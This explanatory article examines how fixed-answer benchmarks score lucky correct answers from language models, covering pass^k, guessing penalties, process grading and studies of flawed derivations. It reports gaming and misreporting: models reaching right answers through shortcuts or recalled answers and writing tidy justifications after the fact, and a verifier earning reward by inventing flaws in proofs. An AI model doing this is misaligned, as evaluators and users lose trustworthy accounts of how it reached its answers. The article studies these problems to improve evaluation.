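# Static question-and-reference benchmarks and the problem of lucky correct answers in evaluating language models

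## How a fixed question and a reference answer produce a score, and what the score leaves out

A benchmark for language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a standard test made up of a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for marking the model's responses. Developers publish benchmark results when they release a model, researchers use them to compare methods, and companies consult them before choosing what to deploy. The makers of many of the best-known benchmarks write each question once, store the correct answer with it, and give a point to any model whose final answer matches.

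Scoring answers against a reference is inexpensive, leaves little to the marker's judgement, and lets laboratories that run the same test compare their results. But the score leaves out almost everything about how a model reached its answer. A model that guessed correctly gets the same point as one that worked the problem out, noticed a slip and fixed it.

### From a question to a percentage

An *item*, or task, is one question with its marking rule. The *reference answer* stored with it is a letter for a multiple-choice question and usually a number or a formula for a mathematics problem. A *grader* compares the model's final answer with the reference. Some graders are a few lines of code that check whether two strings match. Others are language models that check whether two expressions mean the same thing, and people still do some grading by hand.

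An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It runs a command, searches the web or edits a file, reads the result, and chooses its next action. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a score measures the model together with the software around it, called the harness or scaffold, because both affect the result. Graders often check the state an agent leaves behind. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say in its last message that it has booked a flight, but the grader checks the database for a reservation. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from public Python projects, the grader runs automated tests and accepts a repair if the failing tests now pass and the others still pass. This is *outcome grading*, which means scoring only the final answer or final state, regardless of what led to it.

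An agent's *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of its actions, tool results and messages on one task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write it as one string: the opening prompt, the model's first output, the environment's reply, the model's second output, and so on to the end. *Process grading* scores the steps in that string, while outcome grading scores only the final answer or the state that the run leaves behind.

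Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent that attempts a question twice may answer it differently. Let pᵢ be the probability that its final answer to question i matches the reference. An attempt scores 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, and over a benchmark of n questions

expected accuracy = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

pᵢ is the sum of the probabilities of all the trajectories that end in the right answer to question i, so it leaves out how the agent reached that answer. It includes trajectories in which the agent tested its result and trajectories in which it guessed a letter, without distinguishing between them. Two agents with the same distribution of final answers on every question therefore have the same expected score, however different their trajectories are.

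Adding more questions does not help distinguish the two agents, because their scores converge on the same number. A longer test does reduce sampling noise. At a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points with 100 questions and 1.4 with 1,000. But the scores of any two agents with the same average chance of answering correctly will converge, even if their chances differ on every question.

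### Two agents at 70 per cent

Suppose Agent A checks its work. Its first complete solution, the *candidate*, is correct on 40% of questions. When the candidate is wrong, A detects the error 75% of the time, and it repairs two thirds of the errors it detects. It never spoils a correct candidate. Its accuracy is

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.70.

Agent B checks nothing. On a test with four options per question, it knows 60% of the answers and picks at random on the rest:

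0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70.

Three in seven of A's correct answers come from *self-correction*: finding an error in its own draft and repairing it before finishing. One in seven of B's is a *lucky correct answer*, meaning that the process behind it gave no good reason to expect it to be correct. The score reflects neither fact, but both matter outside the test. If the same questions are asked without the four options, B's guesses are rarely correct, and its accuracy drops to about 60%. A's accuracy stays near 70%, provided its drafts did not rely on the options.

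The example generalises. Write c for the share of correct candidates, s for the share of those that the agent spoils while revising, d for the share of wrong candidates it detects, and r for the share of detected errors it repairs. Then

accuracy = c(1 − s) + (1 − c) × d × r.

The published score is a single number that depends on four unknown rates. An agent that drafts 70% of its answers correctly and never revises them scores 70%. An agent that drafts 80% correctly also scores 70% if it fixes none of its wrong drafts and changes one in eight of its correct drafts to a wrong answer. Researchers can measure these rates separately, but only if they can see the draft as well as the final answer.

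There is some evidence that general competence does not reliably bring checking with it, so accuracy may be a poor stand-in for checking. *ClawTrack* (2026), which scores agents' trajectories on four dimensions, found that result verification correlated with the other dimensions at no more than 0.55. In one case, an agent kept to its goal and used its information well in the early turns, then delivered an unverified output and scored zero.

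In *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, Alzahrani (2026) built an agent that allocates an investment portfolio in a simulated market, then tampered with its interchangeable parts one at a time. One part checks the forecasts before the agent acts on them. When Alzahrani bypassed this checker, the outcomes showed no visible change, so an agent can lose its entire checking stage without the outcome measure revealing it. The agent contains no language model and the market is synthetic, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

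### Running the same test again

Repeating the test should help expose lucky answers, since a guess that succeeds once will probably fail on another attempt. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k") for this purpose. It is the chance that all of k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks, whereas the older pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds. If c of m recorded attempts at a task succeed, the unbiased estimate of its pass^k is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all m. For example, three successes in five runs give an estimated pass^2 of 3/10.

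For the two agents, assume that A has a 0.7 chance on every question in every run, and that B guesses afresh each time:

| Measure | Agent A (checks and repairs) | Agent B (knows 60%, guesses the rest) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy, one run | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| pass^2 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| pass^4 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| pass@4 | 0.99 | 0.87 |

Repeating the questions separates the agents and puts B, the guesser, ahead. B's pass^4 is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25⁴, which is barely above 0.60 and fairly reflects what B knows, because the lucky points are almost all gone. A's pass^4 falls to 0.7⁴, or 0.24, because A has to get the draft right or catch the error every time it repeats a question, and sometimes it does neither. Someone who can retry until an attempt works would use the pass@4 row instead and prefer A.

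Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, also start from the fact that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random equally often. To measure outcome consistency, they compute (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the agent's success rate on that task, and average the results. The value is 1 for a task the agent always solves or always fails, and 0 for a task it solves half the time. With many runs, A would get 0.16 and B 0.70. This difference matters to anyone who needs a dependable service, but it doesn't measure whether either agent's reasoning is sound.

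The numbers also depend on the assumptions about A and B. If A's repairs succeeded on the same 70% of questions every time, its pass^4 would be 0.70. If B always guessed the same letter for a given question, a quarter of its guesses would be right in every run, and its pass^4 would also be 0.70. Repeated runs therefore can't filter out a correct guess that is the same every time, or an unsound shortcut that always works.

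Bjarnason and colleagues have the most detailed measurements of where real agents fall between these extremes. They combined three open models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with two scaffolds and two settings of temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, producing 60,000 trajectories. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points.

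Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, did not remove the variation. Floating-point rounding and the way servers batch requests can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. The runs then diverge, usually within the first 1% of their length. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B produced 93 identical tokens (words or pieces of words) about a bug in the Django web framework. At the 94th, one run began to describe a search for a particular class, and the other a look through the source code. The first run went straight to one file and inserted its patch in the wrong place. The second searched more widely and fixed the bug.

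The paper's repeated-run figures can be compared with those of the invented agents. DeepSWE-preview on the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). If it had an equal chance on every task, as A does, pass^5 would be about 0.5%. If it solved the same tasks every time, pass^5 would be 34.4%. The measured value lies between these two. The stronger Devstral-2, run on the paper's own small scaffold, also falls between the corresponding extremes, with 63.5% in an average run and 49.1% in all five. So part of the score reflects tasks the agent solves dependably, and part reflects tasks it solves in only some runs. These figures don't show whether the dependable part rests on sound work.

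With the median run-to-run variation in the study, detecting a true difference of two percentage points between two agents takes about nine runs per agent (at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power). Detecting a difference of one point takes 36 runs per agent, while most papers report one run.

These three models are well behind the best agents of late 2026, but the problem has not gone away. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times per task on a customer-service benchmark and a general assistant benchmark. Outcome consistency was still low throughout, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Scores on a single task can vary much more between runs than average scores do. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which has agents operate business software, one model's three runs on one task scored from 0.000 to 0.679, although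 the researchers had reset the software to the same state before each run.

### Guesses, shortcuts and errors that cancel

Luck includes more than random guessing. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) lists less obvious routes to a right answer: memorisation, spurious correlation, and a flawed chain of reasoning whose errors happen to cancel. All of them raise outcome accuracy just as sound reasoning does, but they behave differently under testing, so it helps to distinguish them.

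A *random guess* among listed options has a known success rate and tends to give a different result on the next run. Agents can also guess through their actions, not just by picking a letter. *ClawTrack* describes a trial in which the agent ran irrelevant searches from the fifth turn to the twelfth and then found the answer by chance. The trial received a perfect task score but a process score of 0.38.

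An *unsound shortcut* is a rule that gives the right answer on the questions at hand for reasons that do not hold in general. One example is simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. Crossing out the shared digit also works on 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, so a model using this rule would get full marks in every run of a benchmark made of those four fractions. On 13/39, the rule gives 1/9, but the answer is 1/3. The model's correct answers would be lucky because they depend on which fractions the test's author happened to choose.

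Some shortcuts use information that the test was not meant to supply. An agent with web access may find the answer instead of working it out, and Luo and Peng (2026) note in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* that conventional accuracy gives both trajectories the same score. Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on what the item is meant to measure. Looking up a date is appropriate in a test of search but not in a test of reasoning. Likewise, if Agent B has memorised 60% of the answers, those correct answers show factual knowledge but not deductive ability.

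*Errors that cancel* are two or more mistakes that together produce a correct answer. For example, an agent asked for the area of a triangle with base 6 and height 4 will correctly answer 12 if it misreads the height as 2 and also forgets to halve the product. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that retrieve documents, uses a similar case to illustrate what it calls the "trajectory blindness" of final-answer accuracy. In that case, a mathematics agent's calculation errors offset each other, so the correct final figure hides a breakdown in planning. A second run will probably expose the mistakes if they happened by chance, but an agent that makes them habitually may repeat both and be right again until it is given a different triangle.

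A model can also reason well and be marked wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, in a flight-booking task, found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the simulated customer a better result than the expected one, but the grader marked the attempt as a failure.

### Marking schemes that discourage guessing

Examiners of human students have long used a standard formula to correct for guessing. If a test has C options per question, and a student gets R right and W wrong, the corrected score is R − W/(C − 1). Someone guessing blindly on four-option questions gets, on average, one right for every three wrong, which gives an expected corrected score of zero. Agent B gets 70 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, so its corrected score is 70 − 30/3 = 60, the number of answers it knows.

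The formula also gives 60 for Agent A, which never guessed. It uses only the counts of right and wrong answers, which are the same for both agents, so it cannot distinguish them. When every model answers every question, the formula only rescales accuracy, so it cannot change the ranking. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* applied a correction for guessing to eight models and found the order unchanged, with ChatGPT-5 first at 78.8% and an early Gemini model last at 19.0%.

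Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models learn from ordinary benchmarks never to decline to answer. They define a binary grader as one that gives each response either 1 or 0, and always gives 0 to an abstention such as "I don't know". Under such a grader, abstaining is never a model's best response, whatever it believes about the correct answer, because some answer has a chance above zero of being right and so has an expected score above zero. A model that signals its uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates (never states a plausible falsehood with confidence) will therefore score lower on every such benchmark than a copy of it that guesses whenever it is unsure.

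Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used all-or-nothing marking, including the science test GPQA, the mathematics test Omni-MATH and the coding test SWE-bench. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model award marks on a ten-point scale, but an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a case from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

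| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gets three out of four questions wrong. On the questions each model answers, gpt-5-thinking-mini is right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. Subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones gives gpt-5-thinking-mini a score of −4 and o4-mini a score of −51.

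As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores 0. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score above zero exactly when p exceeds t. At t = 1/4 the penalty is 1/3, which is the old correction for guessing on four-option questions. At t = 1/2 it is 1, and at t = 0.9 it is 9. Several large examinations have used penalties of this kind, including the Indian JEE and, in earlier years, the American SAT.

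Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put the proposal to a test with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added a simple safeguard: each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. Under ordinary marking the safeguard reduced wrong answers but also reduced right ones, so a developer watching accuracy would have dropped it. Once the questions stated the marking scheme, the safeguard improved the score of every model at every penalty tried. (With a penalty of zero there was no reason to abstain, and the models chose the better of their two answers instead.)

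Penalizing wrong answers but not abstentions would only partly break the tie between A and B, because the size of the penalty determines which of them leads. Of A's 30 wrong answers in 100, it has detected 15 and failed to repair them. Under all-or-nothing marking, it loses nothing by submitting those anyway. Under a penalty, it can withhold them, so its checking affects the score even where its repairs fail. With a penalty of 1/3, A gets 70 − 15/3 = 65, and B gets 60 whether it guesses or abstains. With a penalty of 1, A gets 55, and B gets 60 if it abstains. The scheme measures how well an agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong. That is worth measuring, but it doesn't show whether the agent reached its right answers soundly, since an agent that gets a right answer by crossing out the sixes with full confidence loses nothing under any penalty.

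### What can break the tie

The formal argument assumes a fixed question, a bare final answer, and a grader that checks only whether that answer matches the reference. Changing any of these can reveal a difference between A and B.

The grader can also look at how a model reached its answer. If model A proposes an answer, tests it, finds that it fails and revises it, while model B simply gives an answer, their transcripts will show the difference. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, increasingly analyses transcripts alongside pass rates, partly because software bugs sometimes stop an agent from solving a task it could otherwise manage. A pass rate would record that failure as inability. Transcripts are useful only to the extent that they reflect how the model produced its answer, and a model can write tidy reasoning for a conclusion it reached in some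 other way.

Two agents that give the same answers to the original questions may give different answers when the questions have new numbers, reordered options or altered evidence. For example, crossing out matching digits correctly reduces 16/64 to 1/4 but fails on ordinary fractions. Luo and Peng vary the information available to an agent. They make the correct answer available in one condition and a matched wrong answer available in another, then check whether the score changes accordingly. If an agent's shortcut still worked on every variation anyone could devise, it would be hard to call the agent lucky.

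A benchmark can also ask for answers that contain their own justification. An agent that guesses whether large numbers are prime will be right about half the time if the test has equal numbers of primes and composites. But it has almost no chance of guessing two factors of a large composite number, and anyone can check its answer by multiplying. A mathematical proof that a computer can verify works the same way on a larger scale. In these cases, it doesn't matter how the agent found the answer, because the answer itself shows that it is correct. However, most tasks people give agents, such as handling a refund or surveying a literature, have no comparable check.

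## Mathematics and science questions: right answers without a valid derivation

The distinction between grading answers and grading steps comes largely from work on training models to do mathematics. A developer can reward a model for its final answer (outcome supervision) or for each step of its written solution (process supervision). *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. A model trained on rewards for final answers got 23.5% of the answers wrong, and one trained to imitate human-written solutions got 22.3% wrong. But when people read solutions that ended in the right answer, they found a wrong step in 19.8% of those from the first model and 11.4% of those from the second, though the raters disagreed often enough to make both figures rough. *Let's Verify Step by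 Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used the harder MATH benchmark of competition problems. The researchers collected 800,000 human labels on single steps and used them to train a reward model, which scores solutions so that a program can pick the best of many. The solutions picked this way had the right final answer on 78.2% of test problems, more than those picked with a reward model trained on final answers. The researchers still measured this success by final answers, and they warned that automatic grading misjudges solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

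### What people found when they read the solutions

Answer matching is still the dominant way to test mathematical ability, according to the survey *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies this method's *false positives*, which are solutions with the right final answer but flawed reasoning. Annotators read solutions that a program had already marked correct. The solutions were to 100 problems from MATH, 90 from the AIME (an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999) and 100 from the olympiad-level set Omni-MATH. They came from six open models: three general-purpose Llama models and three Qwen models specialised in mathematics.

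The annotators looked for four kinds of error, and the published examples show how each can end in a right answer:

- *A jump in reasoning.* Llama-3.1-70B answered an AIME problem under seven headings, such as deriving a formula and simplifying it. It never wrote down a formula. It then gave the answer, 245, which is correct.
- *A logical error.* A Qwen model had to maximise |a| + |b| + |c| for a quadratic that stays between −1 and 1 on an interval. It assumed the values of the quadratic at three points, gave no reason for them, and got the correct maximum, 17.
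- *A calculation error.* Another problem turned on the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. The model put the sum at 3.31758. It is about 3.847, but the whole-number part is 3 either way.
- *A conceptual error.* Asked for the last digit of a tower of powers containing 24 copies of the number 24, the model used a tower of four. Both towers end in 6.

These flaws vary in seriousness. The Llama solution gives no reason to believe the answer is 245, while the wrong cube-root sum needs only a small correction. The annotators were free to overlook minor errors that did not affect the answer, so the count depends partly on which errors they considered minor.

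False positives became more common as the problems got harder, and on the AIME problems the general-purpose models had more of them than the mathematical ones. The smallest Qwen model had a lower rate than the 70-billion-parameter Llama. On the AIME problems, 16.0% of the smallest Qwen model's correct answers were false positives, compared with 25.9% for a version trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone. With 90 problems and accuracies near 30%, those percentages correspond to 4 solutions out of 25 and 7 out of 27, and a difference of three solutions is too small to show that answer-only rewards damage reasoning.

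Wang and colleagues also tested whether extra computing time would remove the problem. They sampled up to 256 solutions per question and either took the one that a reward model scored highest or held a vote weighted by those scores. Accuracy rose with the number of samples under both automatic and human marking, but the gap between the two remained.

The gap was wider for pass@N (also called pass@k), which counts a problem as solved if at least one of N attempts gives the correct answer. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem by valid reasoning but reaches the correct answer by luck in 1% of attempts. Over 256 attempts, it has a 92% chance of at least one correct answer, so pass@256 would very probably count the problem as solved, while a measure that also required valid reasoning would give a score of zero.

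Other studies found flawed solutions at similar or much higher rates. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) sampled about 2,000 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and a Claude model judged the reasoning to be flawed in 26.28% of those with correct final answers. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues of 455 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist problems. Among solutions with correct final answers, only 14.3% of those from OpenAI's o3-mini and 12.5% of those from its o1 were fully correct. For DeepSeek R1 and two other models, the figure was zero.

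Figures like these go out of date quickly. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) reported a model whose written proofs scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. Mathematicians marked the proofs, and the best human score was 90. Current models can produce rigorous derivations of hard results, so the useful question is how often they do so when the test rewards only the answer.

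### Miracle Steps

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, tried to explain how a model with a failing argument arrives at the right number. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise. Four annotators then examined its solutions to 170 questions, with four attempts at each, and sorted the false positives into six types:

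| Type | Example of a right answer reached this way | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero; it happens not to be | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Finds a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 for both | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Tests a few cases and declares a rule that happens to be true | 21 |
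| Miracle Steps | Solves a wrong equation to get x = −827, then writes x = 73 on the next line, which is correct | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, as the largest one turns out to be | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

One solution in the paper reaches the right answer through a coincidence that is hard to spot. The question defines a process that reflects a point, moves it up two units and reflects it again, and asks where a point started if six applications took it to (−7, −1). The model counted each of the three moves as a whole application, so it undid the process only twice. Two applications of this process always return a point to where it started, so undoing it twice gives the same result as undoing it six times.

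In a *Miracle Step*, the correct expression appears even though no earlier step could have produced it. Mang and colleagues suspected that the model already had the answer from somewhere else. To test this, they made it answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of questions, depending on the benchmark. They included it for 83% of questions with Miracle Steps and 63% of questions with other false positives.

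Guessing from a small set of possible answers does not explain this well. Sixty-four random picks from the thousand possible AIME answers would include the right one 6.4% of the time. The model's recall was comparable on OlympiadBench, another of the benchmarks, even though the answers there include formulas, intervals and functions. Mang and colleagues conclude that memorisation during the model's original training probably contributes, but they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

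Their case against a simpler explanation, that the problems are easy for this model, is weaker. They point out that even with written reasoning it solves fewer than 20% of them at the first attempt, but a single attempt is a much stricter test than getting the right answer somewhere in a list of 64. The model may also do part of a calculation without writing it down, which would put the right number on the list without any memory of the question. Whether it used memory or unwritten calculation, it had some access to the answer that did not depend on the argument it wrote.

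Stronger models reached right answers through flawed reasoning less often. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions on which the small model had sometimes reached the right answer but never by sound reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 of them correctly, with flawed reasoning in 4 cases. The corresponding figures were 27 and 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 26 and 11 for Claude 4 Sonnet, and 25 and 12 for o4-mini. The questions were chosen to be prone to this problem, so we can infer little from these rates about ordinary use. Annotators also struggled to judge o4-mini's solutions because they were so terse.

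### What changes when training rewards the reasoning

Ye and colleagues give a short formula for why answer-only rewards leave such shortcuts in place. Let α be the share of attempts with valid reasoning, and ε the chance that an invalid attempt still reaches the right answer. If valid reasoning always succeeds, the expected reward is

α + ε(1 − α).

For Agent B, the guesser in the earlier example, α is 0.6 and ε is 0.25, which gives its score of 0.70. If training raised ε to 0.5, the reward would rise to 0.80 without any increase in valid reasoning.

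Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B using marks from a small model instead of a right-or-wrong reward. The small model had learned to apply ten-point marking schemes that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for each training problem. They counted an AIME 2024 problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts had both the right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepted. The share of problems solved rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, and the number of Miracle Steps in the solutions fell from 175 to 50.

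The first comparison exaggerates the improvement a user would notice, because 1,024 attempts give rare successes many chances to appear. The researchers also had people label correct solutions from both models to test Gemini as a judge, and those labels allow a plainer comparison. The share of correct solutions in which annotators found flawed reasoning fell only modestly, from 38% (152 of 403) for the answer-trained model to 33% (153 of 457) for the one trained on marking schemes. The kind of flaw changed more, with harmless slips rising from 67 to 118 as the model wrote longer derivations with more places to go wrong. On the problem about reflections, the retrained model proved that two applications cancel out, answered correctly, and then made an arithmetic mistake while double-checking.

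Gemini's errors as a judge were mostly rejections of sound solutions. It rejected 93 of the 555 solutions that people had found sound and accepted 9 of the 304 they had found flawed. This bias was about equally strong for both models, so it does not explain the improvement.

Rewarding reasoning requires a judge, and developers can train that judge by outcome too. Shao and colleagues trained a verifier to score proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, rewarding it when its score matched an expert's. They noticed that it could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaw. To prevent these lucky correct verdicts, they added another layer of process grading, in which a second model checked whether the flaws the verifier listed were real. The quality of the verifier's analyses then rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on the checking model's scale, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the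 same.

Ye and colleagues used step scores only to choose which solutions to train on, because a model trained directly on the scores learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes. Among solutions with correct answers, discarding the lower-scoring half removed 65.88% of those with flawed reasoning. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50%, so the scores helped modestly.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no step labels. It rewards a model only for correctly predicting whether a solution's final answer is right, and reports that the model gets better at checking steps as a by-product. The argument assumes that the validity of the steps determines whether the final answer is right, which is not true of lucky correct answers.

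### Solution hacking

A solution can avoid every error on these lists and still skip what the question was meant to test. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, call this *solution hacking*. Their definition starts from a question q, its reference answer, the ability C(q) that the question is designed to test, and the set M(q) of methods that experts would accept as exercising that ability. A solution is a hack if its final answer is right but, at an essential step, it replaces C(q) with a shortcut outside M(q). They apply the definition through three tests:

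- *Targeted crux.* The shortcut must replace a step that the question is meant to test. Guessing an incidental value along the way does not count.
- *Capability bypass.* The method must avoid the targeted ability, not exercise it in an unexpected way. A solution may differ from the reference solution without being a hack.
- *Derivational support.* The reasoning must fail to establish the answer independently. Showing that a candidate fits some of the conditions is not enough to establish it.

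Ren and colleagues' main example is a question that gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to produce it. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until one product matched. The primes were correct, but Ren and colleagues classify the solution as a hack because it used a local numerical search instead of the number theory that the question was meant to elicit.

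In physics and chemistry, the usual shortcut is to recall the answer instead of deriving it. One problem requires using the law of elasticity to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope with no natural length. The model got stuck, recalled that the curve is a parabola, wrote "I've seen this", and added two lines of justification.

Checking individual steps does not reliably catch correct answers that lack a valid derivation. A model can find the root of an equation by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval, without making a mistake at any step. Ren and colleagues ran a conventional step checker on 109 correct solutions marked as hacks and 117 marked as clean. It found no error in 14.7% of the hacks, and it flagged 53.0% of the clean solutions for local slips.

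To get a standard for comparison, the researchers had 21 experts with PhDs in mathematics, physics or chemistry label 300 solutions from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One expert labelled each solution without knowing an earlier automatic judge's decision, and later reviewed the label. The experts found hacks in 35.2% of the solutions. The researchers had deliberately included many solutions that the automatic judge had flagged, so this figure is not an estimate of how common hacking is.

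They then built a panel from the same three models. Each judge reads the question and the solution but not the reference answer, and a majority decides. No model judges its own work, so when a panel member wrote the solution, the other two must both vote to flag it.

The panel's verdicts feed into a corrected score, *derivation-adjusted accuracy* (DAA). Let Cᵢ be 1 if the final answer to question i is right and Hᵢ be 1 if the panel flags the solution, with each 0 otherwise. Then

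accuracy = average of Cᵢ

DAA = average of Cᵢ(1 − Hᵢ).

A solution earns credit under DAA only if its answer is correct and the panel does not flag it. GPT-5.5, for example, had an accuracy of 48.1%, and the panel flagged 21.0% of its correct answers, so its DAA is 0.481 × 0.790, or 38.0%.

### Hacking by difficulty and by model

The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% to competition problems and 37.4% to questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of very hard expert-written questions. These are shares of all solutions, including wrong ones, although the formal definition of a hack requires a right answer. With only the strongest current model in each family included, the shares fall to 16.1% for competition problems and 26.3% for HLE.

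Factors other than difficulty also affect how often solutions are flagged. The panel flagged 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a demanding physics set, and 42% on HLE's mathematics questions. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers and names are easier to guess and check than the symbolic formulas PHYBench asks for, but they do not claim to have shown that this causes the difference.

The share of *correct* answers that the panel flagged ranged from 8.2% to 44.1% across eleven models. Six of them show how the correction changes the scores:

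| Model | Accuracy | Share of correct answers flagged | DAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 leads on accuracy, and Kimi-K3 leads on DAA. Newer models usually hacked less than their predecessors. With one outside judge scoring each family, the hacking rate across all solutions fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4, and from 50.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 20.4% for Opus 4.7. It then rose to 35.2% for Opus 4.8.

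Ren and colleagues also tested four instructions telling models not to take shortcuts. The strictest required the model to begin by naming the principle it would use, label each key step as derived or guessed, and decline to answer if any key step was a guess. On 1,008 solutions to competition and HLE questions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, DAA fell from 34.7% to 31.3%, and models declined to answer 22.5% of the time, up from zero.

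They argue that if the models had really been able to solve the questions they answered by shortcut, forbidding shortcuts should have produced more honest derivations and a higher DAA. Instead, most of the lost score turned into refusals. That reading is fair but incomplete, because the strict instruction also reduced the number of acceptable answers. Of the 8.2 points of lost accuracy, 4.8 came from flagged answers and 3.4 from answers the panel would have accepted. In physics, where few correct answers depended on shortcuts, DAA dropped from 26.7% to 20.9%.

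A milder instruction, which explained the grading rule and allowed exhaustive search where search was the intended method, worked better. Accuracy fell only to 39.8%, and DAA rose slightly to 35.1%. On competition mathematics, where models could more often solve the problems without shortcuts, telling them to prove that their answer was the only possible one raised DAA from 51.9% to 56.2%. So models sometimes take a shortcut when they could have derived the answer.

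### How much the judges' errors matter

The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the labelled solutions, but a rule that called every solution clean would already have agreed on 65%. In mathematics, the panel agreed on 79.6%, far above the rule's 54%. In chemistry, it agreed on 64.9%, slightly below the rule's 67%, so the chemistry figures deserve little confidence.

The panel missed 40 of the 103 solutions that experts called hacks, or 39%, and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 that they called clean, so about a third of its flags were mistaken. Because misses outnumbered false alarms, Ren and colleagues treat all their hacking rates as lower bounds.

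That inference depends on how common hacking is, because a set with more clean solutions produces more false alarms. If the panel's error rates were the same as on the labelled set, it would overcount hacking whenever the true rate was below about 30%. But the panel flagged only 2.2% of the easy solutions, so its error rates evidently change between sets and can't simply be carried over from the labelled one.

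Ren and colleagues avoided this difficulty in a separate correction that used their earlier single judge. They adjusted its results for how often experts confirmed its flags and how often experts found hacks in solutions it had passed. For the three strongest models, this raised the estimated rate from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. An undercount therefore looks likely for hard questions as a whole, but it is much less certain for a low figure such as Gemini's 8.2%.

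Gemini's solutions were also harder to flag because Gemini is on the panel and could not grade itself. Both remaining judges had to agree, whereas two votes out of three were enough to flag a solution from Kimi-K3 or GPT-5.5. The same rule applies to all three panel members among the eleven models, so small differences in DAA between them and the other models should not decide a ranking.

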